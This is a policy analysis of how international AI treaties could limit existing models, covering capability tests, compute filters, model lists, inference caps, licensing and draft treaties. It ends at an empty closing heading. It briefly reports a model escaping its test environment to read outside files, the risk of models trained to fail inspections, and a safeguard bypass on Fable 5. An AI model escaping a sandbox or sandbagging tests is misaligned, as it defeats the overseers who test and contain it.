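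In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July, according to its report on that model. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself. It says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It adds that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

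Anthropic has reworded some of its threshold definitions. Until a revision in the first half of 2026, CB-2 was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on a site that tracks changes in company policies. Anthropic called the change a clarification. In April, it had also reworded its threshold for automated AI research, and said that this didn't significantly change the substance either. Both claims may be fair, but a treaty party that reworded a threshold shortly before its own model reached it would have difficulty convincing a rival that the substance was unchanged.

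Companies also treat similar results differently. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it began an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by May, while Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview from general release. The companies may have had good reasons, such as different safeguards. But two rival governments could disagree just as easily, and each would want its own model to fall below the threshold.

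Rival states probably could not accept each other's judgments in this form, because a finding of breach could lead to sanctions. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard, like a compute threshold, would suit reversible duties, such as declaring a model and locking it away. To require deletion, a treaty would need something closer to the expert demonstrations in September, with inspectors from both sides watching. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, and that countries should try to harmonise their standards of evidence.

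### Testing a model without taking its weights

National safety institutes are the most obvious candidates to run the tests. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of these institutes with the power to pause development, but they also quote the British institute's statement that tests cannot yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. A network would make the results harder to dismiss as one country's opinion, but it could not make the tests more accurate.

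Testers don't need a copy of the weights. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol on its own machines and gave METR access through an online interface, including access to a version without the usual safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning. The same approach could work between states, but the terms would have to change. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A foreign ministry with the same right of approval could block any result it disliked.

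Another weakness of an online test between rivals is that the holder could copy the test questions once they reach its computers, then train its next model to answer them or to fail them. METR has a milder version of this problem with open-weight models, so it runs its private tasks only with hosting companies that promise to retain no data.

One solution is to run the tests in a sealed room in the holder's country. The holder brings the weights, the agency brings its tasks on an encrypted drive, and both sides inspect the computers beforehand. Nothing in the room has a network connection. Inspectors can question the model and train a temporary copy to check for hidden abilities, but they never see the weights. They leave with an agreed set of scores, and both sides watch as every storage device used in the test is destroyed.

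Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a similar problem in nuclear inspection. They developed equipment that could measure plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether it met agreed criteria, without revealing a warhead's design. AI tests need more than a pass-or-fail result, because someone has to read the model's work to check whether it cheated, as METR's reviewers do. Inspectors would therefore see much of the model's output, and they would need to be present for a week or two instead of an afternoon.

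The model's output during a test may also be dangerous. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI is disclosing to the software's maintainers. Inspectors from a rival state could memorise such flaws during a treaty test and take them home, so the rules would have to require immediate disclosure to the maintainers. The test room also has to be secure against the model itself. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rates as low severity.

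Capability tests do not show that the tested model is the one the state declared, which is a separate verification problem. Testing also cannot start until the holder admits to having a model or inspectors find one.

### A test alone, a compute filter or a list of models

If a capability test were the only trigger, the limit would in principle cover every model that scored above the threshold, whatever its size or history, including small distilled models. But an agency could not apply it in practice, because Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and a team that needs two weeks for each test can complete only 26 a year. People who downloaded a model also could not know whether it was legal until somebody tested it. A test alone makes sense mainly when inspectors already have a suspicious file.

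Putting a compute filter before the test makes the workload manageable. If there are 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, as projected, testing each for two weeks would take one team a little over six years, or seven teams about a year. Scholefield and colleagues find that many treaty proposals already work roughly like this, with evaluations deciding whether a model above the threshold may go further. A treaty limiting possession could presume that every model above the filter is covered until a test clears it. This would give developers a reason to cooperate and to make the model perform honestly enough that inspectors believe the result.

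The combination works best for lawfully held models, because a lawful developer has training records and can submit the model for testing. It works less well for stolen models, because a thief is unlikely to submit them for testing and the filter may miss a small distilled model.

For stolen copies of known models, a named list would work better. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three such lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little peaceful use, such as sarin, while Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene. Some entries name a whole family of compounds by their chemical structure, so a small change to the molecule does not take it off the list. An entry in an AI treaty could likewise name a model and cover its derivatives. The technical body would test the original once, with its owner's help. Any copy would then count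 as a listed model, so the agency would not have to test the thief's copy.

A list is also the only one of these designs that an ordinary person or a cloud company could easily comply with. They could check their files against published names and digital fingerprints, although an altered copy would have a different fingerprint and need closer inspection.

An AI agreement can't directly copy the chemical weapons schedules because they change too slowly. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, states agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, but the change took effect only in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. New AI models can come out much faster. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5.

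A single government can act much faster, as the US order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, because it does not have to persuade anyone else or publish its evidence. An international list would need published criteria and a way to add models before all members agreed. For example, the technical body could list a model provisionally whenever it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and the entry would stand for 90 days unless the members voted to remove it. The United States and China may well refuse to give a technical body that power over their own models.

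A list also cannot include a model that nobody has reported. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers unlisted chemicals by banning any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. An AI treaty could not use intent to identify which general-purpose models to restrict, so it would have to rely on testing.

The designs therefore work best together. A compute filter and a test would decide which declared models go on the list, and the list would also cover stolen copies and derivatives of those models. If inspectors found an unknown file, they would first compare its weights with those of listed models. If nothing matched, they could count its active weights and test it if it was large enough to be presumed covered. They could also test a smaller file if they had specific reasons to suspect it. The holder would have to keep the file sealed in the meantime. If the holder refused the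 test, the file should be treated as covered, because otherwise holders could easily keep unlisted models by refusing.

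## Limiting how models are run

A running limit restricts what people may do with a model once they load it onto chips, but not possession of the model's file. Unlike a training limit, it covers models that already exist, including stolen ones. It also depends on hardware, which inspectors can find and count more easily than the files covered by a possession limit. Its main weakness is that running one copy of a model takes very little hardware.

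### Capping the speed of inference

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the US non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes two hard caps in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). The total computation behind any AI output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and inference could not run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers and hosts would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

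A cluster running at the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and the reporting levels have the same ratio. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100s, which is right for 16-bit arithmetic, and with about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which is right only if they use 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, it would take more than 400 B200s. A treaty therefore has to specify how it counts operations at different precisions. MIRI's draft multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with, so a chip gets about the same rating at either precision.

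It is less clear which computation should count toward the speed cap. Under Aguirre's definition, a computation counts toward an output if changing its result could have changed that output. Two strangers' chats with the same model don't affect each other, so they would count separately, but a thousand copies that pass messages to one another would count as one system. This distinction is sensible because cooperating copies can take on much larger projects. But to apply it, an inspector would have to know which conversations influenced which. Aguirre's shortcut is to use the speed of the whole cluster, which is easier to measure but treats a popular chatbot and a team of cooperating copies alike.

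Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips themselves. A chip could stop after a set amount of inference unless it received a new signed permission, and a treaty could require signatures from several governments. He believes current chips already have the features needed for a first version. But Scher and colleagues expect another two to five years of development before such features could withstand a capable state secretly trying to cheat, and inspectors would have to be on site until then.

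### One copy and a thousand copies

MIRI's draft requires monitoring only for clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, so a cluster of 16 H100s could run a model with one trillion weights unmonitored. Stored as 8-bit numbers, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to eight. That would still allow a single copy to run, because at 4 bits per weight the model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on eight H100s.

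One loaded copy of a model can handle many conversations at once, because each time the chips read the weights they can produce a token for every conversation. Sixteen H100s can read a terabyte of weights at most about 54 times a second. A cautious estimate is 40 conversations at 25 tokens a second each, or 1,000 tokens a second in total and about 86 million a day. The table applies these figures to three thresholds.

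| Threshold | H100-equivalents | Copies of the trillion-weight model | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters | 16 | 1 | 86 million |
| Aguirre's reporting level | About 1,000 | About 60 | About 5 billion |
| Aguirre's speed cap | About 100,000 | About 6,000 | About 500 billion |

Running a thousand copies takes 16,000 H100s, which would cost about $500 million at MIRI's price. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a site of that size.

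An attack on a computer network that works only 2 percent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 200 independent attempts. If each attempt takes a million tokens, the unmonitored cluster could make all 200 in a little over two days. Attacking 10,000 networks this way would take the cluster 63 years, but a thousand such clusters could do it in about 23 days.

Limits on running AI models restrict large-scale use much better than small-scale use. They would make it hard to replace a large research staff with AI or to monitor a whole population's messages, but they would do little to stop a group that needs help with one weapon or one break-in.

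MIRI's limit is also looser for inference than it appears, because it counts operations per second and ignores memory. Scher and colleagues chose this measure because speed matters more than memory for training. For inference, memory is often the tighter constraint, so a limit on running models should cap memory as well as speed. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules on sales to China, has less than a sixth of the H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. A cluster of 107 H20s would stay within 16 H100-equivalents and hold more than 10,000 gigabytes, enough for nine copies of the trillion-weight model with memory left over for the computation.

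### Slowing the links between chips

A treaty could also slow the connections between chips without restricting the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes networking equipment with a physical switch that inspectors could check. Chips inside a small group, called a pod, would communicate at normal speeds, such as 400 gigabits per second, while links between pods might be limited to one megabit per second. The aim is to make large training runs take about a hundred times longer while leaving inference possible.

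This works because training sends far more data between chips than running a model does. In a typical large training run, each pod processes different data, and after every step the pods exchange their calculated changes to the weights (Scher 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). For a 200-gigabyte model, sending one full set of changes takes four seconds at 400 gigabits per second but about 18 days at one megabit per second, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Sending the trillion-weight model's output of 1,000 tokens a second requires only about 0.03 megabits per second.

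A pod's size determines which models it can run. At 8 bits per weight, a pod of 64 H100s, the size in Scher's example, could hold four copies of the trillion-weight model with memory left over for running them, while a pod of eight could not hold even one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on training, but it notes that very small pods could prevent inference on the largest models.

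Slow links do not limit the total amount of inference, because a thousand pods could each run a copy of the model and the copies could work together by exchanging text. A government could get around MIRI's limit on unmonitored clusters in the same way, by putting 16 H100s in each of a hundred buildings and connecting them over ordinary internet lines. This would violate MIRI's draft, which counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, but the traffic would be hard to tell from any other text. Slow links may also become less effective against training, because researchers are developing methods that exchange changes less often. Scher considers that an open problem.

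### Licensing the hosts

A treaty could let only licensed hosts run frontier models. Hosts might be cloud companies, developers or government data centres, and they would have to keep records, check customers' identities and admit inspectors. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that heavy inference may require cloud data centres, which gives regulators some leverage. That leverage weakens as distillation produces smaller models that people can run on their own hardware.

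Checking customers is also harder for inference than for training. *Beyond Training* explains that a customer for a large training run is usually a big, identifiable organisation that books chips for long periods. Inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, often automatically, and can spread them across many accounts.

*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways of controlling inference. Companies already use some of the technology needed for 15 of them, but the paper rates none as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed on five. The conclusion about states is still plausible, because a government that operates the computers can falsify their records or retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions. Licensing would mainly help governments control companies and private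 users. A treaty between governments would have to rely more on limiting chips and stationing inspectors beside them.

### MIRI's argument for acting early

Scher and colleagues would avoid most of these controls by stopping training early, while people can still run every existing model freely. Inspectors would then only have to check that nobody is training a new one. This no longer works once a model could cause a catastrophe just by being run, or could do much of the work of AI research and so find better algorithms that make up for a shortage of chips. Scher compares waiting for clear evidence of such a model to driving towards a cliff in fog, because the model may already exist by the time the evidence appears.

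Inference is harder to check than training because most of it would be allowed. A large training run is a single long job on thousands of chips, and a treaty can forbid it outright. Inference consists of a vast number of short jobs, and an inspector may have to know what the model is working on to find the forbidden ones. A request to make a program run faster might be routine maintenance or part of developing the next model. Scher says finding out whether anyone is using models for AI development "looks like a much harder problem".

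A treaty could instead limit how many chips may run a dangerous model, which would not require anyone to inspect the content of requests. Such a cap would restrict harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. Governments would therefore have to choose between this cap and a more selective limit, which would require inspectors or the host to examine what users do.

In August 2025, Scher told an audience that, as far as he knew, nobody had trained a dangerous model. That same month, his group judged that existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer.

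### Whether that was still true in 2026

The evidence on cyberattacks has changed most since then. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level, and Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of firms because of its cyber abilities, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*. Anthropic has also placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, the lower of its two levels for help with biological and chemical weapons. All of these abilities come from running a finished model.

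This evidence warrants caution because the companies were judging their own products, and sceptics doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional. Astra broke into a hardened browser in a test, which falls far short of disabling a country's power grid. But anyone who claims that no dangerous model exists must now believe that both companies are overstating what their models can do, so it is no longer safe to base a treaty on that claim.

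The evidence on whether models can do AI research is more indirect. METR's tests cover part of what AI researchers do, and models can evidently handle much longer tasks than they could when MIRI made its judgment. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was unreliable on tasks that take people about two hours, but by March 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The tasks METR uses are still separate and have clear goals, while a research programme also needs someone to decide which questions are worth pursuing.

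If models were already speeding up AI research dramatically, new models would probably rise well above the earlier trend. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models, which is some evidence that progress has not accelerated. This evidence is fairly weak because METR could not measure Sol's time horizon reliably. A steady trend could also mean that AI assistance is making up for research problems getting harder.

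MIRI's premise depends on what models can do, not on how fast they are improving. With ordinary progress, OpenAI went from GPT-5 to Astra in about 13 months. If progress has not accelerated, governments have more time before AI systems can carry out most AI research, but they still have to deal with the cyber and biological abilities that companies have already reported. A treaty negotiated now should include limits on running the most capable models.

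### What lawful users would lose

Suppose 100 million people each want five 1,000-token replies a day from the trillion-weight model. Generating those 500 billion tokens a day would take about 5,800 copies on 93,000 H100s, which is close to Aguirre's cap. A cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents would serve only about a million people. These estimates are cautious. Efficient hosts could serve several times as many people with the same chips, and many models need less computation because they use only some of their weights for each token. Even so, a cap low enough to prevent mass attacks would probably also keep the model from being widely used.

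A limit on who may use a model avoids this in principle, but it can also cut off people it doesn't target. In June 2026, a US order restricted foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

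Limits on what models may be used for are harder still, because lawful and harmful requests can look the same. Anthropic said the safeguard bypass behind the order essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. A programmer maintaining the software would make the same request. Refusing such requests takes a useful tool away from defenders, but answering them shows attackers where the flaws are. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that some users had already complained that Fable 5's restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity were too broad.

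Officials could also abuse the power to approve how models are used. The order followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk does not claim that the dispute caused the order. It quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who argued that such decisions need clear rules and protection from political favouritism. Under a treaty, a rival government might use the same power to hold back another country's companies. Published criteria and short deadlines for decisions would reduce this risk.

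Checking how models are used would also intrude on people's privacy. *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual requests affects users in a way that monitoring training runs does not. People ask chatbots about their illnesses and legal problems, and few governments would let foreign inspectors read their officials' requests. Companies already scan requests for signs of biological weapons work, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this scanning is comprehensive and think it might become less reliable as models improve.

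Under Aguirre's less intrusive proposal, chips would report how much computation they had done without giving anyone access to the data or the model, and their owners could inspect the reporting software. These reports would be enough to enforce a speed cap, but they would not show what people use the model for. To enforce limits on what the model is used for without reading private requests, inspectors could require the host to screen all requests, then send forbidden test requests to see whether the host blocked them. This would probably work for a company that serves the public, but a government running a model for its own agencies could block the test requests and leave its officials' requests unscreened.

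## How draft agreements treat models that already exist

A limit on running models covers old models as well as new ones. Most published proposals limit training instead, so they need a separate rule for models that already exist. Miotti's full draft treaty would make it illegal to keep any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while MIRI's would let people continue to keep and run such models.

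### A ban with no transition

Miotti's treaty bans possession and other acts involving systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, anyone who develops or uses a system must show that they follow safeguards, such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. A separate paragraph bans developing or using, but not possessing, human-level AI and other "highly dangerous" systems at any level of compute.

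The ban has no exception for existing models and no grace period for disposing of them. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it, so the first two members would have that long to get rid of every model above the threshold. States that joined later would have 30 days.

When Miotti published the draft in November 2023, several well-known models already exceeded its compute limit. By the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and 780 billion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, and GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ and would have stayed legal with safeguards. Falcon 180B's developer in Abu Dhabi had published its weights two months before the draft, so everyone who had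 downloaded them would have held a prohibited system.

By mid-2025, the ban would have covered the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted as trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. At least three of these are open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

All of this assumes a generous reading of Miotti's definition of FLOP, which counts only 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training arithmetic with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a literal reading would leave out nearly all the work in a modern training run, and hardly any new model would reach the threshold. Converting by bit length doesn't fully solve the problem. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, so its 3 × 10²⁴ operations would count as roughly a quarter of that, or 7.5 × 10²³, just under the threshold. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of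 operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher.

Later reductions of the threshold would also take effect without a transition. For example, a cut to 5 × 10²³ FLOP would have made it illegal to possess Llama 2 70B.

The draft makes no exception for official copies either. It describes an international agency that would research "highly powerful" AI systems and could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. But the agency would have to work in some member state, and every member state would have to prohibit possession of the systems the agency was meant to study.

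Still, a flat ban has the advantage of treating all states alike, and nobody has to decide which companies deserve to keep their models. Developers also gain nothing by hurrying to finish a model before the treaty takes effect, since they would have to give it up. In 2023 a ban would have affected a small number of organisations, but every new model above the threshold, and especially every published one, has made it more disruptive and harder to enforce.

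### What MIRI's draft leaves in place

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let people keep old models, partly because many are already public. They think that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them", but that governments can still prevent large modifications to them.

The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it caps at 10²³ FLOP. That is about 3 percent of the original training compute for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.2 percent for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule is oddly strict for small models. Someone with an old model that took 10²² FLOP to train could use at most 10²³ FLOP to train it further, but could use up to 10²⁴, with approval, to train a new one from scratch.

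The post-training cap is also easier to evade than the main one. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half of their capacity would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one reason they are willing to leave clusters of this size unmonitored. The same cluster would reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. (The six months given earlier assumed slower 16-bit arithmetic.) A group with one hidden cluster of this size could therefore modify an old frontier model up to the legal limit in that time, and then continue past it.

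Scher and colleagues cite two arms treaties to justify a training cap below the level that developers have already reached. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits that forced the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of warships, which it listed by name. The START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to each phase out more than four thousand warheads. These precedents support a stricter agreement than MIRI's draft, because they reduced what states already had and the draft doesn't require anyone to give up a model.

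The draft agreement is much stricter about existing chips than about existing models. States would have 120 days to find every large cluster, list its chips and move them into declared facilities, and would have to update the list every 90 days. Scher and colleagues argue that this is necessary even if new chips soon far outnumber old ones, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

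Much the same could be said of models, since an old model stays just as capable when newer ones are released. The likely reply is that someone could use unmonitored chips to train a far more dangerous model, while an old model that was safe to run in 2025 is probably still fairly safe. This reply depends on the group's judgment that existing models were safe to run, and the cyber and biological abilities that companies reported in 2026 have weakened the case for that judgment.

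Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to bring most existing chips under control by declaring them when they join an agreement. MIRI's draft has no comparable declaration for existing models, but its plan for reaching the treaty in stages includes something similar. In the second stage, the United States and China would send each other confidential yearly reports on "high-consequence AI systems", describing what the systems are for, what they can do, and which hardware and data centres they run on. The reports would not include the weights. Both countries would also give notice before major deployments, and other states could voluntarily report how many large models they have.

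The treaty comes in the fourth stage, and its articles require a register of chip clusters but not of models. A state could therefore report its frontier models for years and then lawfully stop once the treaty took effect. This looks more like an oversight than a decision, because Scher and colleagues describe the stages as only one possible path.

Models that predate the agreement could also go untested. The draft's technical body may require tests of models "created via declared training or post-training within the limits of Article IV", which doesn't cover an older frontier model unless somebody trains it further. Yet according to the notes on the same article, a new prompting method could make an old AI do much better on a critical test.

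Legally, these gaps would be easy to close. Under the draft, an amendment takes effect once all members of the Executive Council agree to it, so at first the United States and China could on their own add a possession limit for all parties. Other states might well hesitate to join a treaty on those terms.

### Models from illegal training runs

MIRI's draft requires a state that discovers a training run above the cap to report it, and to halt it if it is still under way. The run may resume only with the technical body's approval, which implies that someone keeps the partly trained weights in the meantime. The version of this article on If Anyone Builds It, the website of the 2025 book that argues for such a treaty, has the same rule. Neither version covers the weights from a finished run.

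Suppose a company secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the cap, and inspectors find out a month after training ends, when it is too late to halt the run. The draft presumes that the company was trying to build superintelligence, but not that it succeeded, so the ban on deploying superintelligence doesn't clearly apply to the model. On a strict reading, the company may run the model even though training it broke the rules.

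The Executive Council could respond by ordering closer monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware, or calling for sanctions. The draft gives these only as examples, so the council could probably also order the state to delete the weights. But an offender with a seat on the council could refuse. The draft's "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, must stop once the coalition certifies that "the relevant activities have ceased". A training run meets that condition once it finishes, even though the model it produced is intact.

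One more sentence in the treaty could require states to destroy or surrender the weights from any prohibited run and any models derived from them. Without such a rule, a company or government that hides a run until it finishes can keep the resulting model. American regulators have already imposed similar orders on companies. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo app, delete face-recognition models it had developed using customers' pictures, after accusing the company of misleading users about the feature.

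MIRI's draft also does little about stolen models, since it has no general rule against possessing one. The victim could use the dispute procedure, which lets any party raise a concern about an ambiguous situation. The accused state must then acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide "clarification" within five days, but it could meet both deadlines with a flat denial.

The draft's rules on who may see the technical body's own copies of models also conflict. One article requires the body to pass on all the information it receives to the United States and China. Under another, parties will not gain access to models they did not train. If weights count as information, the technical body can't obey both. In the draft on the If Anyone Builds It site, the agency shares information about a declared run only if it finds a violation, which removes most of the conflict. The problem is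 limited in any case, because it mainly concerns newly trained models below the 10²⁴ cap.

A state that wants to leave MIRI's treaty must give 12 months' notice and help ensure that it cannot train or deploy systems above the thresholds, including by handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The withdrawal article doesn't mention weights, and its list of hardware doesn't include clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. A departing state could therefore keep its old models and enough chips to run a few copies of them. Miotti's treaty requires only six months' notice and sets no conditions, but a state that had complied with it would have no prohibited weights to keep.

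A shorter notice period would make this problem worse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, because members may need to react quickly if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. But a state that has kept a frontier model in storage doesn't need to build a training data centre before using the model.

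### Proposals that mainly limit development

Most other proposals regulate how developers build models, so their thresholds don't determine what should happen to existing models. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would set a compute threshold above which national safety institutes would audit the model and the developer's security and management, and could pause development. A pause would have no effect on a model that is already finished.

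Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* (2023), as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, reserves development above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibits it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The laboratory's monopoly would mean little at first, because about 30 existing models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, a hundred times the level at which the monopoly begins. Unless companies handed these models over, the laboratory would open with less capable models than the firms it was supposed to replace. If the 10²³ threshold also applied to possession, the laboratory would be the only lawful holder of LLaMA's largest version, even though that model has already leaked.

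Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose a framework convention based on levels of risk instead of compute. It would prohibit development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. A risk-based test could in principle apply to existing models too, because it doesn't depend on when a model was trained.

*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a plan by Miotti, Bilge and two colleagues, associated with the campaign group ControlAI. They prefer compute to the number of weights as a threshold because compute is easier to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten, in their tables of enforcement measures, credit Miotti and colleagues with proposing licences for developers or users, approval by an authority before training, and kill switches. Requiring approval before training would not cover models that have already been trained, but a licence to use a model could cover both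 existing and new ones.

Ananthi Al Ramiah and others' 2025 plan for governing compute includes licences that chips need to keep working, caps on chip production, and identity checks on cloud customers, according to the same tables. Licensed chips could block old models as easily as new ones, so the licences might indirectly restrict existing models. But Koopmanschap and Barten list eight categories of measures for detecting hidden chips and find none of them in the plan, so it would do little to stop someone from running an old model on old, undeclared chips.

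Finke assumes a cap on training similar to MIRI's and asks when states should relax it. Finke recommends fixing a period in advance and setting up a new organisation at its start to specify the conditions for developing AI safely. States would raise the cap in steps as these conditions were met. Finke also found that none of the major treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Raising the cap gradually means that some existing models prohibited in one year might be permitted a few years later, which matters for the choice between storing and destroying them.

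### The EU's rule for models already on the market

The European Union's AI Act already has a transition rule for existing models. Under Article 111, companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to meet the Act's requirements. Companies that released models later had to comply from the start, although the European Commission could not impose fines for the first year.

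The Commission's guidelines relax the rule further. A company doesn't have to retrain an old model, or make it unlearn data, if it cannot undo what it did in the past. If information about the training data is missing, or would take disproportionate effort to recover, the company may leave it out but must disclose and justify the omission.

The Act treats "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, more leniently. A system already in use when the high-risk rules begin to apply is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by a separate deadline. This exemption spares owners the cost of redoing old products, but it also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make the products safer.

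| | Miotti's draft (2023) | MIRI's draft (2025) | EU AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, safeguards above 10²¹ | Ban on training above 10²⁴ and post-training above 10²³, approval above 10²² | Extra duties above 10²⁵ |
| Acts banned | Development, deployment, transfer, possession and use | Training above the caps, some research, developing or deploying superintelligence | Selling or offering a model without meeting the duties |
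| Existing models | Banned, with no transition | Holders may keep and run them, but not modify them heavily | Two years to comply |
| Open-weight models | Banned like any other | Same rules as other models | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Stolen copies | Banned | No general rule on holding them, but post-training caps apply | No duty for someone who only stores a copy |
| Models from illegal runs | Banned | The run must stop, with no rule on finished weights | No limit on the size of a run |

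The EU AI Act's two-year transition works because regulators know who the companies are and the companies want to keep selling to Europeans. A company that doesn't want to comply can take an old model off the market and keep the weights. Many will probably do this anyway, since developers often replace their models well within two years. The Act also exempts models that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among those a treaty would most need to cover.

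Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting the system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A company can recall a model on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published.

### Why published weights cannot be recalled

A developer that withdraws an open-weight model can delete its own files and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same. But it usually doesn't know everyone who downloaded the model, and it can't delete their copies. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a takedown notice against a program that downloaded the weights, but the copies already on file-sharing networks kept circulating.

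Even a very effective recall would achieve little against determined users. Suppose people have downloaded a model a million times and governments get 99.9 percent of the copies deleted. A thousand copies remain, and any holder can share the model with the whole world again. If governments instead destroyed 99.9 percent of the world's AI chips, the remaining chips could do only a thousandth as much computation.

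People also modify the models they download, and a modified copy no longer matches the original's digital fingerprint. To recognize these copies, hosts such as Hugging Face would have to compare the model weights directly, and they can only examine files that people upload to them.

Removing a banned model from the main sites still has some value. Most people wouldn't bother to look for it elsewhere, and companies would stop building products on it. Governments could also keep large data centres from running it. These steps would mainly affect people who obey the law or need many chips, and would barely affect an intelligence service or a criminal group with one server.

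Published models can come close to the frontier, as Kimi K3 shows. A treaty that exempted all published weights would therefore exempt some near-frontier models, and its strict rules for closed ones would achieve less. The exemption would carry little risk if published models were years behind the frontier.

A published model cannot be recalled, so governments have to act before a dangerous one is published. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States start working with China now on shared standards for open-weight models and tests, with a focus on biological and similar weapons. A treaty could also ban publishing new models above a threshold while allowing those already published. The case against such a ban is that outside researchers, small companies and poorer countries rely on open-weight models, and without new ones they would come to depend on a few American and Chinese firms.

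### Allowing, freezing, licensing, withdrawing or destroying

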